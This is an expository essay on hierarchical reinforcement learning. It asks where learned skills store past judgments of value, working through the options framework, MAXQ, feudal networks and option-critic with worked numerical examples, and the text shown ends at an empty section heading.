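# Stored value in the choice among learned skills in hierarchical reinforcement learning

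## Skills, options and the places where value can be stored

Reinforcement learning is the study of how an agent can learn, by trial and error, to collect as much reward as possible. The agent may be a robot or a program that plays a game, and psychologists have also applied the theory to rats and people. In the simplest version, the agent chooses one small action after another. Hierarchical reinforcement learning adds a level at which the agent chooses among skills, each a way of behaving that can run for many steps. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues, 2025) compares skills to functions in a programming language, which a programmer can call without reading the code inside.

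An agent with several learned skills needs some way to choose which one to use next. The obvious way is to remember how much reward each skill has led to in the past. Whether the agent needs such a memory is harder to tell than it seems, because past judgments of a skill's worth can be stored in several parts of the agent, in forms that may not look like judgments.

### Reward, policy and value

A woman goes out each morning to buy bread. At any moment she is in some state, which includes where she is standing, whether the door is open and whether she has her purse. In each state she can take one of several actions, which in this theory are very small, such as a step or a turn of the wrist. Each action leads to a new state and brings a reward, which is a number, such as 1 when she eats the bread and 0 the rest of the time.

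Later rewards count for less, because each extra step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount rate, γ, between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives with the tenth action from now counts for 0.9⁹, or about 0.39.

A policy is a rule that gives, for every state, the probability of taking each action there. The value of a state *s* under a policy is the discounted reward the agent can expect if it starts in *s* and keeps to that policy:

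V(s) = E[ r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … ]

where r₁ is the reward after the next action, r₂ the reward after the one following, and E stands for the average over whatever chance may bring. The function that assigns such a number to every state is the value function. A similar function, usually written Q, gives the value of taking a particular action in a particular state and keeping to the policy from then on.

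Value is a forecast of reward, and it can be wrong or out of date. When the woman reaches the bakery door, her reward is still 0 because she has eaten nothing, but the value of standing there is high because bread is close.

### Options

Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, gave skills the formal shape that much later work has kept, and called them options. An option has three parts:

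- a set of states in which it may start;
- an intra-option policy, the rule that picks the small actions while the option runs;
- a termination condition, which gives for each state the probability that the running option stops there.

One of their examples is an option for opening a door. It can start wherever there is a door, its policy covers reaching for the knob, grasping it and turning it, and it stops once the door is open. After each action the agent reaches a new state, and the termination condition gives the probability that the option stops there. A single action also counts as an option that always lasts one step, so an agent can compare a muscle twitch with a trip across town in the same terms. Klissarov and colleagues note that researchers often simplify this scheme by letting options start anywhere or making them stop after a fixed number of steps.

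An agent's repertoire is the set of options available to it. When one option stops, a rule called the policy over options, or "the chooser" for short, determines the next one. For the woman with the bread, the repertoire might include opening the door, walking to the bakery and walking to the fishmonger. The chooser is whatever makes her set off for the bakery once the door is open.

The value of an option in a given state is the discounted reward the agent can expect if it starts that option there and follows the chooser afterwards. An agent that has the correct values for the best use of its repertoire can choose perfectly well by taking the option with the highest number, and Sutton and colleagues point out that it then needs no model of the world. (How an agent learns these numbers is a separate matter.)

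An option model predicts where an option will end, how long it will take, and how much reward the agent will collect on the way. *Model-based hierarchical reinforcement learning and human action control* (Botvinick and Weinstein, 2014) gives the example of buying cinema tickets online. The model might put the chance of getting tickets at 95%, of a sell-out at 3% and of a hung website at 2%, and also predict how long each outcome takes to reach and how pleasant the procedure is. The estimate of pleasantness comes from past reward, so even an option model contains some stored value.

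Finally, a pseudo-reward is a reward used only to train one option. Sutton and colleagues used pseudo-rewards in a small grid world of four rooms joined by hallways. An option for reaching a particular hallway received 1 for ending in that hallway and 0 for ending anywhere else outside the room. The environment itself gave no reward, but the agent still learned the values it needed to reach the hallways. Sutton and colleagues took the hallways as given subgoals and left open where subgoals come from.

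### Cached values and the revaluation test

An agent can estimate an option's value in two quite different ways. Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005) were not the first to distinguish them, but they did so clearly in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*. They wanted to explain why brains seem to contain more than one system for choosing actions, and they attributed the difference between the systems to what each one stores.

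A model-free, or caching, agent stores a single number for each action or situation, summarizing the expected long-run reward, and uses these numbers to choose. A model-based, or searching, agent uses a model of the world when it has to choose. It chains together short predictions (out of the door, along the street, into the shop, bread) and adds up the reward at the end of each chain. Botvinick and Weinstein apply this distinction to skills. A model-free hierarchical agent stores values for its options as well as its small actions, whereas a model-based one tries options out in its internal model before committing to any of them.

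Reading a stored value takes little computation, while search takes time and memory and becomes error-prone over long chains. But the stored value doesn't record which reward produced it. If the woman's cached value for walking to the bakery is 0.8, that value could have come from bread or cake.

This lets experimenters tell the two apart by observing behavior. In the standard version, which Daw and colleagues describe, hungry rats learn to press a lever and then enter a food magazine to get a pellet. The experimenter then makes the pellets less appealing, either by letting the rats fill up on them or by pairing them with illness. When the rats get the lever back, no pellets arrive, so pressing teaches them nothing new about the food's value. A rat that searches should press less, because its chain of predictions ends in food it no longer wants, while a rat that reads a cached value should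 press about as much as before, because nothing has yet changed the value stored for pressing.

The general form is a revaluation test, in which the experimenter changes what the outcomes are worth and then checks whether the agent changes its choices before it has had a chance to learn from their new outcomes. The woman fails this test if she hears on Tuesday that the baker's flour is bad and still sets off for the bakery on Wednesday.

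Such a test is harder to interpret when an agent combines search with caching. Daw and colleagues remark that programs commonly search partway along a path and then use a cached value for the rest. An agent that does this passes the test if the spoiled outcome falls within the part it searches, but may well fail if the outcome lies further off.

An agent that has a model can still rely on stored values. Sutton and colleagues use "planning" to mean computing a value function from a model, and an agent can do that on Monday and use the result on Friday. If the reward changes on Wednesday, the stored result is out of date, like any other cached value, until the agent plans again. The test shows whether the agent computed its values before or after the reward changed.

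### Four places for a past judgment

The most obvious place to store value is the chooser. It may hold a value for each option in every state and pick the option with the highest, or it may hold only probabilities. Klissarov and colleagues divide the ways of learning a policy into value-based methods, which estimate values and act on the largest, and policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy itself to raise expected reward. The formula for that adjustment uses a value during training, but the finished policy can run without it.

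The termination condition can also depend on a judgment of value, though an option that runs on a timer needs none. Sutton and colleagues consider an agent that has option values for its current chooser and drops the running option wherever continuing is worth less than choosing afresh. They prove that the agent does at least as well from every state as it would without interrupting, and strictly better from any state where such an interruption might occur. In their example, a navigation task with seven landmarks and one option for travelling to each, an agent that runs every option to its end takes 600 steps to reach the goal, and one that interrupts takes 474. The best possible route in small moves takes 425.

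The intra-option policy, which determines how the agent carries out a skill once it has picked it, can also store value. Botvinick and Weinstein describe agents in which the difference between received and expected reward trains the policies inside the options as well as the values of the options. So the woman may walk to the bakery along the sunny side of the street because that side was once more pleasant. Her route reflects that old judgment even on a day when she has good new reasons for going. An engineer can also write an intra-option policy by hand, as with the landmark options, each of which heads straight for its target.

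Stored value is easiest to overlook in the repertoire, the set of options an agent has. An agent cannot choose an option it does not have, however accurate its values are. Sutton and colleagues give a small example in their four-rooms environment, where they moved the goal from a hallway to the middle of a room. Planning with the hallway options alone could never completely solve that task, because each of them takes the agent to a hallway. The agent needed its single-step actions back. If past reward decided which options an agent built or kept, then past reward limits all its later choices, including the ones it makes by careful search. That condition may not always hold. Klissarov and colleagues describe methods that build options to perform well on a task, but also methods that build them for variety of behaviour, and variety is not obviously a judgment about worth.

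### What "necessarily" demands

The claim is that choosing among skills *necessarily* carries over past judgments of what was worth doing, so a single counterexample can refute it. If one working design stores no such judgment in its chooser, then the chooser does not need one, even if many other systems store one there. The same reasoning applies to the other three places where value can be stored.

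The word "working" is an important condition in that sentence. An agent that picks its options at random stores no evaluation of them in its chooser, but this is notable only if the agent also completes its task reliably.

Showing that an agent can do without stored value in each of the four places separately does not show that it can do without it in all four at once, because removing it from one place may only move it to another. For example, a planner that recomputes the value of every option might still choose from a set of options that past rewards selected. Refuting the claim outright would require a single design with no stored value in any of the four places.

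When Sutton and colleagues chose hallways as subgoals, they made a judgment about what is worth reaching that the agent did not learn from reward. It seems better to count such a judgment as stored value only if it comes from the agent's own history of reward. Otherwise the claim is trivially true of anything designed on purpose.

The claim that an agent chooses among skills using stored value has two senses. In the narrow sense, the agent stores numerical values and reads them when it chooses. In the broad sense, its behaviour reflects what was once worth doing, but it stores no such numbers. A trained policy-gradient chooser is one example, and action chunking, in which an agent executes a sequence of actions as a unit, is another. A chunk need not have a value attached to it, and *Optimizing the depth and the direction of prospective planning using information values* lists chunking and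 cached values as separate ways of avoiding search.

The two senses require different evidence. The narrow one requires finding a stored quantity that tracks past reward and that the agent compares across options. The broad one requires showing only that the agent would choose differently now if its past rewards had been different. Almost anything trained on reward meets the broad condition somewhere, so the broad claim is much easier to defend and correspondingly less informative. A revaluation test cannot decide between the two senses, because an agent acting on pure habit, with no value stored anywhere, would keep pressing the lever just as an agent using a cached value would.

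On one view, choosing a skill is simply reading a stored value. Others hold that an agent with a suitable model can compute each skill's value when it chooses, and so need not store it. A separate line of work trains skills without any reward, which would keep past evaluations out of the skills themselves, even if the agent relies on stored values to choose among them. On the remaining view, the set of skills is itself a record of what led to reward in the past, so an agent with no stored values can still be choosing among skills that past rewards determined.

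## The view that choosing a skill is reading a stored value

In the simplest account of skill choice, an agent reads a cached value for each option it could start and takes the option with the highest value. A theorem supports this account, and so do several learning algorithms that apply the theorem in working agents.

### A skill as one long action

The usual setting for reinforcement learning is a Markov decision process (MDP), in which every action takes one step and the probabilities of the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action. A semi-Markov decision process (SMDP) lets actions take varying amounts of time. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and, for each action in each state, the expected discounted reward and the joint probability distribution of the action's end state and duration.

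Sutton and colleagues prove that for any MDP and any fixed set of options, choosing only among those options and running each one to its end is an SMDP. The SMDP has the same states as the MDP, and its actions are the options. Once an option starts in a given state, its policy, its termination condition and the environment determine the expected reward and the probabilities of where and when the option will end, regardless of what happened before it started.

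So the woman who goes out for bread can treat the walk to the bakery as a single action that takes a while. Researchers already had methods for learning in SMDPs, and the theorem lets them apply those methods to skills. McGill University's *More on Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a set of lecture slides, likewise states that the algorithms for learning and planning are the same at every level of abstraction.

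The theorem has two conditions that practical agents often don't meet. The options must stay fixed, but many agents keep improving their skills while they use them. Each option must also run to its end, but some agents interrupt their options or learn when to stop. The theorem shows that an agent *can* choose skills by reading stored values, but not that it must. It guarantees that every fixed repertoire has a correct set of option values, but an agent could compute those values from option models when it needs them.

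### How the agent learns the numbers

The standard method is SMDP Q-learning. Each time an option stops, the agent adjusts the value stored for that option in the state where it started:

Q(s, o) ← Q(s, o) + α [ r + γᵏ max Q(s′, o′) − Q(s, o) ]

Option *o* started in state *s*, ran for *k* steps and stopped in state *s′*, collecting a discounted reward of *r*. The "max" term is the highest value the agent currently stores for any option *o′* that it could start in *s′*, and γᵏ discounts that value for the *k* steps. The first two terms in the brackets add up to a new estimate of the option's value, based on this one run. Subtracting the old estimate gives the error, and the step size α, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much of the error the agent corrects.

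Suppose the woman's stored value for walking to the bakery is 0.40. The walk takes five steps and brings no reward, and the best option she has on arrival is worth 0.90. If γ is 0.9, the new estimate is 0.9⁵ × 0.90, or about 0.53. If α is 1/8, the stored value moves an eighth of the way to the new estimate and rises to about 0.42.

Everything in this calculation is either something that happened on the walk or another stored value. No term predicts what would happen if she went somewhere else. The next time she stands at her front door she can compare the number for the bakery with the number for the fishmonger, and she needs no model of either trip. (The 0.90 was itself an estimate, so if it was wrong, the error has now begun to spread to the value of the walk.)

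The view is strongest for an agent that has no model and treats its options as indivisible units, because its only evidence of an option's worth is the rewards and stored values it encountered on earlier runs.

### The four-rooms experiment

Sutton and colleagues tried the method in their four-rooms grid world, where each room has two hallway cells as exits. The agent can try to move up, down, left or right. It moves in the intended direction with probability 2/3 and in each of the other three directions with probability 1/9, and it stays where it is if it hits a wall. There are eight hallway options, two for each room. Each option follows a shortest path to its hallway while limiting the risk of entering the other one by accident, and stops once the agent is outside the room. The experimenters supplied these options in advance, so the agent had to learn only when to use them.

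Every episode began in the upper-left corner, and the discount factor γ was 0.9. The goal was either G1, a hallway, or G2, a location inside a room. For each goal, the experimenters compared three sets of options: the four single-step moves, the eight hallway options, and all twelve together. With probability 0.1, the agent picked at random from the available options; otherwise it took one with the highest stored value.

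The agents with hallway options reached either goal much sooner than the agent with only single steps, even in the first episode. When the goal was G1, they remained faster throughout, which Sutton and colleagues attributed to less exploration. When the goal was G2, the agent with only hallway options did worst in the long run. None of its options ends at G2, so it could only run between hallways until it slipped onto the goal by chance. The agent with all twelve options avoided this problem, though its advantage over single steps was smaller than with G1.

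The first-episode result is weaker evidence for the stored-value view than it may appear. If only the goal brings reward, the agent's values hold no record of success until it first reaches the goal, so they can't have guided it there. The help came from having skills that cross a whole room. Stored values can explain only later improvement. The long-run loss at G2 comes from the limited repertoire of skills, not from bad values.

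The McGill slides report a similar trade-off in a warehouse task with eight commodities and space for 500 items. Hand-made options, which order nothing until stock crosses some threshold, helped at first but did slightly worse than single orders in the long run. A planning method produced the values here.

### Learning about skills the agent is not using

SMDP Q-learning is wasteful, because a walk of twenty steps produces only one update. Sutton and colleagues therefore introduced intra-option learning, in which the agent looks inside its options. After every small action, it updates each option whose policy would have picked that action in that state:

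Q(s, o) ← Q(s, o) + α [ r + γU(s′, o) − Q(s, o) ]

U(s′, o) = (1 − β(s′)) Q(s′, o) + β(s′) max Q(s′, o′)

In these formulas *s′* is the state one step later, *r* is the reward for that step, and β(s′) is the probability that the option stops there. U is the value of arriving in *s′* with the option still running. This is the option's own value in *s′* if it continues, and the value of the best available option if it stops. When the bakery and the fishmonger both lie to the left of the woman's door, one step to the left updates her values for both walks.

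To test this, the experimenters had an agent wander the four rooms by choosing single moves at random. It never selected a hallway option, yet the values it learned for those options approached the correct ones. An agent can therefore learn a skill's stored value from rewards it received while doing other things, without ever having selected the skill. The value is still a summary of past reward that the agent reads when it chooses.

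The method needs options whose decisions depend only on the current state, so an option that stops on a timer may have to finish before the agent can evaluate it. The proof that the values converge also covers only options with deterministic policies.

### One skill's worth, shared by several tasks

A chooser with a set of options forms a two-level hierarchy. Dietterich (2000), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition*, worked out how to store values in deeper hierarchies, where skills call other skills much as subroutines do in a program. A programmer divides the problem into subtasks and specifies when each one ends, which smaller subtasks or actions it may call, and a pseudo-reward for the states in which it may end. The agent then learns a policy for each subtask, and the subtask and its policy together form an option.

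MAXQ splits the value of calling a child *a* from a parent subtask *i* into two parts:

Q(i, s, a) = V(a, s) + C(i, s, a)

V(a, s) is the reward the agent expects while the child runs. C(i, s, a), the completion value, is the discounted reward the agent expects after the child ends and before the parent ends. If the child is a single action, V is the expected reward for that action. If the child is a subtask, V is the value of the best call that subtask can make, so the same formula applies again one level down.

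Dietterich's main example is a taxi in a grid of 25 squares, four of which are marked red, green, blue and yellow. A passenger waits at one marked square and wants to go to one of the four. The reward is −1 for each action, 20 for a delivery, and −10 for an illegal attempt to pick up or put down the passenger. The whole task calls two subtasks, Get and Put. Both call a third, Navigate, which drives to a marked square.

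Suppose the passenger is at red and wants to go to blue, and the taxi is one move south of red. The value of this situation is the sum of four stored numbers:

- −1 for the move north;
- 0 for completing Navigate, which that move finishes;
- −1 for completing Get, by picking up the passenger;
- 12 for completing the whole task, since seven moves and a put-down cost 8 and the delivery earns 20.

The total is 10, which is also what a direct count gives: ten actions and one reward of 20.

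Get and Put share the values inside Navigate. *State Abstraction in MAXQ Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* states the general rule that a parent's reward for calling a child equals the child's value. If the drive to red becomes longer and the taxi learns this while fetching passengers, its estimate for delivering passengers to red changes as well. The completion values higher up adjust less directly. The 12 in the example already accounts for the drive to blue, and if that drive became longer, the 12 would stay the same until the taxi had finished another Get.

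The agent here has to search the paths down through the hierarchy and add up the values along each, which is more than looking up a single number. But it predicts no future states while doing so, and every value in the sum comes from past reward.

Sharing can also save memory. Ordinary Q-learning needs 3,000 values for the taxi task, one for each of six actions in 500 states. Plain MAXQ needs 14,000, but the number falls to 632 with simplifications such as letting Navigate ignore where the passenger is. Dietterich tested the method on a harder version of the task, in which moves sometimes slip and the passenger may change destination soon after setting off. With the simplifications, MAXQ reached the best policy its hierarchy allowed after about 40,000 steps, and ordinary Q-learning took roughly twice as long to do as well. Ordinary Q-learning eventually did better, because the hierarchy was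 slow to respond when the destination changed. Without the simplifications, MAXQ took longer to converge than ordinary Q-learning, so the hierarchy alone does not explain the faster learning.

Sharing works only when the rewards inside a skill don't depend on facts that the skill's values leave out. Dietterich gives the taxi a fuel tank and a penalty of 20 for running out of fuel. The values for Navigate can't account for the penalty unless they depend on the fuel level, which should be irrelevant to steering. He solves this by having the programmer assign the penalty to the top of the hierarchy.

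Pseudo-rewards cause a different problem. A subtask might receive a pseudo-reward of 0 for ending where it should and −100 for ending anywhere else. If these numbers entered the ordinary values, the parent tasks' estimates of the real reward would be wrong. The agent therefore learns two completion values, one that includes the pseudo-reward and guides choices inside the subtask, and one that excludes it and is used by parent tasks. The pseudo-reward still affects the parents' values indirectly, because it changes what the subtask learns to do. In one of Dietterich's examples, a robot must leave a room by one of two doors, with 2 steps still to go from the upper door and 6 from the lower. Both doors have a pseudo-reward of 0, so the robot learns to take the nearer one. Its stored values are accurate for the route it takes, but that route is sometimes longer than the one through the other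 door.

### Managers and workers

Later systems replaced the list of named skills with a continuous range of subgoals. *FeUdal Networks for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Vezhnevets, Osindero and colleagues, 2017) describes a neural network with two parts, a Manager and a Worker. The Manager sets a goal, which is a direction of change in a state space it has learned. In the paper's experiments, the goal's horizon was ten steps. The Worker picks the individual actions and receives both the ordinary reward from the environment and a pseudo-reward for moving in the goal's direction.

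The Manager learns from the environment's reward alone. During training it estimates the value of the current state, compares this with the reward that follows, and shifts its goals towards directions that turned out better than expected. Once trained, it produces a goal without comparing stored values for the alternatives. It fits the stored-value view only in the broad sense that its choices reflect past reward.

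*Data-Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced HIRO, in which the higher level gives the lower level a state to reach and sets a new one after a fixed number of steps. The theorem's requirement of fixed options matters here because the higher level learns partly from old experience. A record that a goal led to a high reward describes what the lower level did with that goal at the time, and the same goal may produce quite different behaviour once the lower level has learned more. As *SHIRO* (2022) describes it, HIRO relabels the old records to correct for changes in the lower level. *Inter-Level Cooperation in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2019) found a similar improvement from this correction in a separate implementation. A stored judgment of a skill can thus go out of date even when the reward has stayed the same, because the skill has changed.

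*HERAKLES* (2025), which concerns agents built on language models, uses a version of feudal networks as a baseline. Klissarov and colleagues describe newer families of methods that find skills in recorded data or draw on large language models, and give the example of a robot whose language model plans over meaningful skills. That model may choose "open the door" without a value for the skill learned from the robot's own rewards, and the stored-value view would not describe such a choice.

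### Whether further learning corrects the values

Stored values are past judgments even though the agent keeps revising them, because a revised value is still one that the agent learned earlier and reads when it chooses. If the bread gets worse, each trip to the bakery lowers the value of going there, and eventually the old loaves hardly affect it. This revision is a good reply to the objection that stored values are bound to be wrong.

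The revision can also be slow. The usual proofs of convergence require step sizes that shrink towards zero, though not too fast. An agent with a step size of 1/8 corrects an eighth of an error on each run, but only a thousandth once the step size has shrunk to 1/1,000. It then adapts slowly if the world changes.

A more serious problem is that an agent learns little about options it has stopped trying. If it overrates an option, it will tend to choose that option and discover the mistake, but without exploration it may never return to one it underrates. In the four rooms, an agent with all twelve options typically has six available at once, so random exploration selects any particular one in about one choice in sixty. If the woman gives up on the bakery after a bad loaf, she won't discover that there is a new baker. Intra-option learning doesn't help, because she learns nothing about the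 bread from the steps her two walks share. The convergence proof for that method assumes that the agent takes every action in every state infinitely often.

Dietterich describes a case of this in the taxi task. The taxi normally begins Put at the square where it has just collected the passenger, so it rarely tries putting the passenger down anywhere except the four marked squares, and its values for doing so elsewhere remain poor. If the agent trains this way and then switches to re-choosing the best-looking action at every step, it relies on those poor values and does badly. Dietterich proposes making the switch gradually, while the agent is still exploring. *SHIRO* adds entropy to the objective, which rewards the agent for varying its choices, and reports that this makes learning more efficient.

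None of this helps if an engineer turns off learning before deploying the agent. The stored values then stay as they were at the end of training, no matter how many bad loaves the agent brings home.

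## Option-critic, where one reward shapes skills, stopping and choice

In the four-rooms experiments described so far, the experimenters supplied the skills, and the agent learned from reward when to use them. In *The Option-Critic Architecture*, Bacon, Harb and Precup (2016) used reward to train the skills as well. Their agent starts with a fixed number of untrained options. It learns the policy inside each option, when each option should stop, and which option to choose from the task reward alone, without subgoals or pseudo-rewards written by hand. The same history of reward therefore affects all three, and none of them has to be a table of values.

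### Three linked values

The name comes from actor-critic methods, in which one part of the agent (the actor) behaves and another part (the critic) estimates values that help to train it. Here the actor consists of the intra-option policies, the termination conditions and the chooser. The critic uses three values, each defined in terms of the next:

Q(s, o) = Σₐ π(a | s, o) Q(s, o, a)

Q(s, o, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) U(s′, o)

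U(s′, o) = (1 − β(s′)) Q(s′, o) + β(s′) V(s′)

Q(s, o) is the option value, averaged over the small actions that the option's policy π might pick. Q(s, o, a) is the immediate reward for taking one of those actions, *a*, while option *o* is running, plus the discounted value of wherever the action leads. P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that it leads to *s′*. U(s′, o) is the value on arrival used in intra-option learning, except that V(s′) replaces the value of the best option. V(s′) is the average value of the options the chooser might pick in *s′*, weighted by the probability of each choice.

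Suppose the woman is one step short of a corner on her walk to the bakery. From the corner, carrying on to the bakery is worth 0.50 and turning off to the fishmonger is worth 0.70. Her chooser always takes the best option, so V is 0.70. If the bakery walk has an even chance of stopping at the corner, U is 0.60. With γ at 0.9 and no reward on the way, the step forward is worth 0.54. If a step back is worth 0.44 and her policy takes each step half the time, the value of the bakery option where she stands is 0.49.

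### How reward trains the skills

The *intra-option policy gradient theorem* gives the direction in which to change the policies' parameters, θ, so that expected reward rises:

Σₛ,ₒ μ(s, o) Σₐ [∂π(a | s, o) / ∂θ] Q(s, o, a)

The weight μ(s, o) measures how often the agent is in state *s* with option *o* running, with later visits counting for less. In practice, the agent makes each action it takes more likely in proportion to that action's value, rather than computing the whole sum. In their Atari experiments, Bacon and colleagues first subtracted Q(s, o) from this value, so that only actions better than the option's average became more likely. The woman's step forward is worth 0.05 more than her average, so she becomes a little more likely to take it next time.

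These action values include what happens after the option ends. Dietterich's robot took the nearer of two doors because both earned the same pseudo-reward, even when the other door lay on a shorter route. An option-critic agent would also count the steps beyond the door, because U includes their value in the option's action values. That should produce better skills for the training task, but it also makes each skill more specific to that task, since the way the agent crosses a room depends on where the reward was beyond the door.

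### How reward trains the stopping rule

If β(s′) rises slightly, U changes by that amount multiplied by V(s′) − Q(s′, o). The same difference with its sign reversed is the option's advantage:

A(s′, o) = Q(s′, o) − V(s′)

The advantage is positive if continuing is worth more than letting the chooser pick again, and negative if it is worth less. The *termination gradient theorem* shows that the effect of the stopping rule on total reward is a weighted sum of these local effects, one for each state in which the agent may arrive with an option running. After each step the agent therefore updates the parameters ϑ of the termination condition:

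ϑ ← ϑ − α [∂β(s′) / ∂ϑ] A(s′, o)

When the woman reaches the corner, the advantage of the bakery walk is 0.50 − 0.70, or −0.20. Suppose the agent stores one number ϑ for each option in each state and converts it into a probability with the sigmoid function, β = 1 / (1 + e^−ϑ). An even chance of stopping corresponds to ϑ = 0, where the slope of the sigmoid is 0.25. If the step size α is also 0.25, the update gives

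ϑ = 0 − 0.25 × 0.25 × (−0.20) = 0.0125

and the probability of stopping rises from 0.5 to about 0.503. If the values at the corner stayed the same, about 265 arrivals would bring it to 0.9.

The result depends on the chooser. If her chooser picked between the two walks at random, V would be 0.60. The bakery walk would then have an advantage of −0.10, so it would learn to stop at the corner. The fishmonger walk would have an advantage of +0.10, so it would learn to continue.

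### What remains when the values are gone

Suppose that after those 265 arrivals an engineer deletes every value in the critic. The bakery walk still stops at the corner nine times out of ten, because the agent computes that probability from ϑ alone. The stopping rule still reflects the critic's earlier estimate that fish was worth more than bread, but the engineer couldn't tell from ϑ what the two values were, or even that they were compared.

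The chooser in the four-rooms experiment used option values, so it would stop working if they were deleted. This dependence is a feature of that particular experiment. Klissarov, Bacon and colleagues (2017), in *Learnings Options End-to-End for Continuous Action Tasks*, trained the chooser by policy gradient too, with its own parameters. Removing the critic from such an agent after training would not change its behaviour, and the agent would then contain stored value only in the broad sense.

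The interruption rule that Sutton and colleagues proposed in 1999 drops a running option whenever Q(s′, o) is less than V(s′), meaning that the advantage is negative. Bacon and colleagues describe their theorem as a gradient-based version of interruption. But the 1999 rule makes the comparison at every step using the current values, whereas option-critic uses the comparison only to adjust a stopping probability that the agent acts on later.

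Suppose the bakery walk has learned to stop at the corner only one time in twenty, and the critic then learns that the bread is bad. An interrupting agent turns off the next time it reaches the corner. An option-critic agent still carries on to the bakery nineteen times in twenty, and its stopping rule changes slowly because the slope of the sigmoid at 0.05 is about a fifth of its slope at 0.5. Stopping needlessly at the corner does less harm, because the chooser can pick the walk again.

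The interruption rule responds to a change only if the values it uses reflect that change. If those values come from a cache that hasn't been updated since the bread went bad, the interrupting agent also keeps walking to the bakery.

### When the goal moves

Bacon and colleagues tested how well their agent recovers when the goal moves in the four-rooms grid world. At first the goal was in the east doorway, and each episode began in a random cell. After 1,000 episodes the goal moved to a random location in the lower right room. A move failed with probability 1/3 and sent the agent to a random neighbouring cell. The reward was 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere, and γ was 0.99.

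"The Option-Critic Architecture" compared option-critic with two agents that had only small actions. One was an ordinary actor-critic, and the other used SARSA, which learns a value for each small action and updates it using the value of the agent's next action. On average over 350 runs, option-critic learned the first task about as fast as the others and recovered faster after the goal moved. When the agent had four or eight options, they tended to stop near the doorways, although nobody had told the agent that doorways mattered.

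The skills seem to have stayed useful after the old values had become misleading. An option that leads to the lower right room is useful wherever in that room the goal lies, and values that point to the east doorway probably didn't help much. But the experiment can't establish this, because the agent kept and continued training its skills, stopping rule and values. To separate their effects, an experimenter would have to reset the values while keeping the skills, and do the reverse in other runs.

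Another possible explanation has little to do with skills as such. *When Do Options Help?* (Liu and Jing, 2026) re-examined option-critic in four rooms with its original settings, which multiply every advantage by 250 before it affects an option's policy. If an option starts with four equally likely actions, a single advantage of 0.032 is enough to raise one action's probability above 0.999. The option then almost never tries anything else in that state and stops learning there. Because the critic has learned very little early in training, the action the option settles on is close to arbitrary.

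Liu and Jing found that a typical option had settled on a bad action in about three fifths of states, a problem they call "policy necrosis". Adding options didn't improve any single option, but it made it less likely that all of them had settled on a bad action in the same state. That probability fell from 59% with one option to 4% with eight. When they restored some random exploration inside the options halfway through training, an agent with a single option needed 55.4 steps on average instead of 306.7, slightly fewer than the 56.4 that agents with eight options needed without the change.

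The ordinary actor-critic in the goal-change experiment used the same extreme setting for its policy but had only one policy. So option-critic may have recovered faster partly because its several skills gave it more chances of a usable action in each state. Liu and Jing did not test a moving goal, so this remains a guess. Their result does show that one early estimate can fix what a skill does in a state, and that later corrections to the values barely change it.

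### Why options shrink

Options trained only on reward tend to get shorter until each lasts a single step. In theory an agent can behave optimally with small actions alone, so reward alone doesn't favour keeping an option running. The learning updates also favour stopping, because if the chooser always takes the best option, V equals the highest option value and no option can have a positive advantage. As Liu and Jing point out, each update then either raises the probability of stopping or leaves it unchanged. A temporary error in the values can make an option more likely to stop in some state, and no later update of this kind will reverse that.

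To address this problem in their Atari experiments, Bacon and colleagues added 0.01 to the advantage, so that an option slightly worse than the best would still learn to continue. Harb, Bacon and colleagues (2017) justified this in *When Waiting is not an Option*. Choosing an option takes computation, while following one takes very little, so they penalize the agent by a deliberation cost, η, each time it switches. If an option continues with probability κ at every step, the average penalty per step is (1 − γκ)η. With γ at 0.99, this is η for an option that lasts one step and about η/9 for one that continues with probability 0.9.

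The termination update includes the cost as a margin η, replacing A(s′, o) with A(s′, o) + η. Suppose η is 0.01 and, from the corner, the woman's bakery walk is worth 0.50 and her other walk 0.505. Without the cost, the bakery walk has an advantage of −0.005, so the update makes it more likely to stop there. With the cost, the sum is +0.005, so the update makes it more likely to continue. With the original values of 0.50 and 0.70, the margin is far too small to change the direction of the update.

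Harb and colleagues tested a deliberation cost, η, on four Atari games. Without it, the probability of stopping an option rose quickly to 100%. In Amidar, where the player must cover a grid of paths while avoiding enemies, agents with the cost kept to one option for long stretches and stopped mainly at intersections. Setting η to 0.02 raised the final score from 512 to 880 in Amidar and from 2,625 to 20,100 in Hero. But the results were erratic. When the agent also counted future switching costs, one small value of η gave a score of 0 in Hero. The right value of η depends on the size of the rewards, and someone has to set it by hand.

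A deliberation cost makes stored value matter more because it favors longer options. An agent with long options can go many steps without choosing again, so it relies on its stopping rule for longer than an agent that chooses at every step. The cost reflects the designer's preference, not the rewards the agent has received.

*Opportunity-Cost Option-Critic* (Ammoura, Kayal and Daher, 2026) makes the cost depend on past reward too. The target for the cost is the running option's value minus that of the best alternative, or zero if the alternative is at least as good. An agent can't learn this cost by maximizing reward, because a cost only reduces the total, so the best cost would be zero. The agent therefore trains a separate predictor to match this target, in effect storing the comparison a second time.

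Ammoura and colleagues tested it in Pinball, where the agent steers a ball past obstacles, and moved the goal after 250 episodes. In the next ten episodes, agents with the gap-based cost reached the goal 52% of the time, against 18% for those with a fixed cost. There were only ten runs of each, and the results varied widely. Ammoura and colleagues attribute the improvement to the fall in the old options' values, which reduces the cost of leaving them. They acknowledge that outdated estimates of the gap may persist for a while after a change. Here too the agents kept everything they had learned, so the test compares two kinds of cost and can't separate the effect of the skills from that of the values.

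The learned stopping rule may not contribute much. Liu and Jing trained agents that stopped their options after every step, and compared them with ordinary option-critic agents in a version of four rooms where each step carries a penalty of 1. With one, two, four and eight options, the ordinary agents needed on average 962.5, 821.4, 377.2 and 117.4 steps to reach the goal, and the agents that always stopped needed 963.2, 822.3, 384.4 and 122.5. With the original reward, learned stopping helped with two options and hurt with eight. Most of this evidence comes from one small grid world, but it suggests that an agent trained this way can often do without what its stopping rule has stored.

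### Stopping rules that ignore reward

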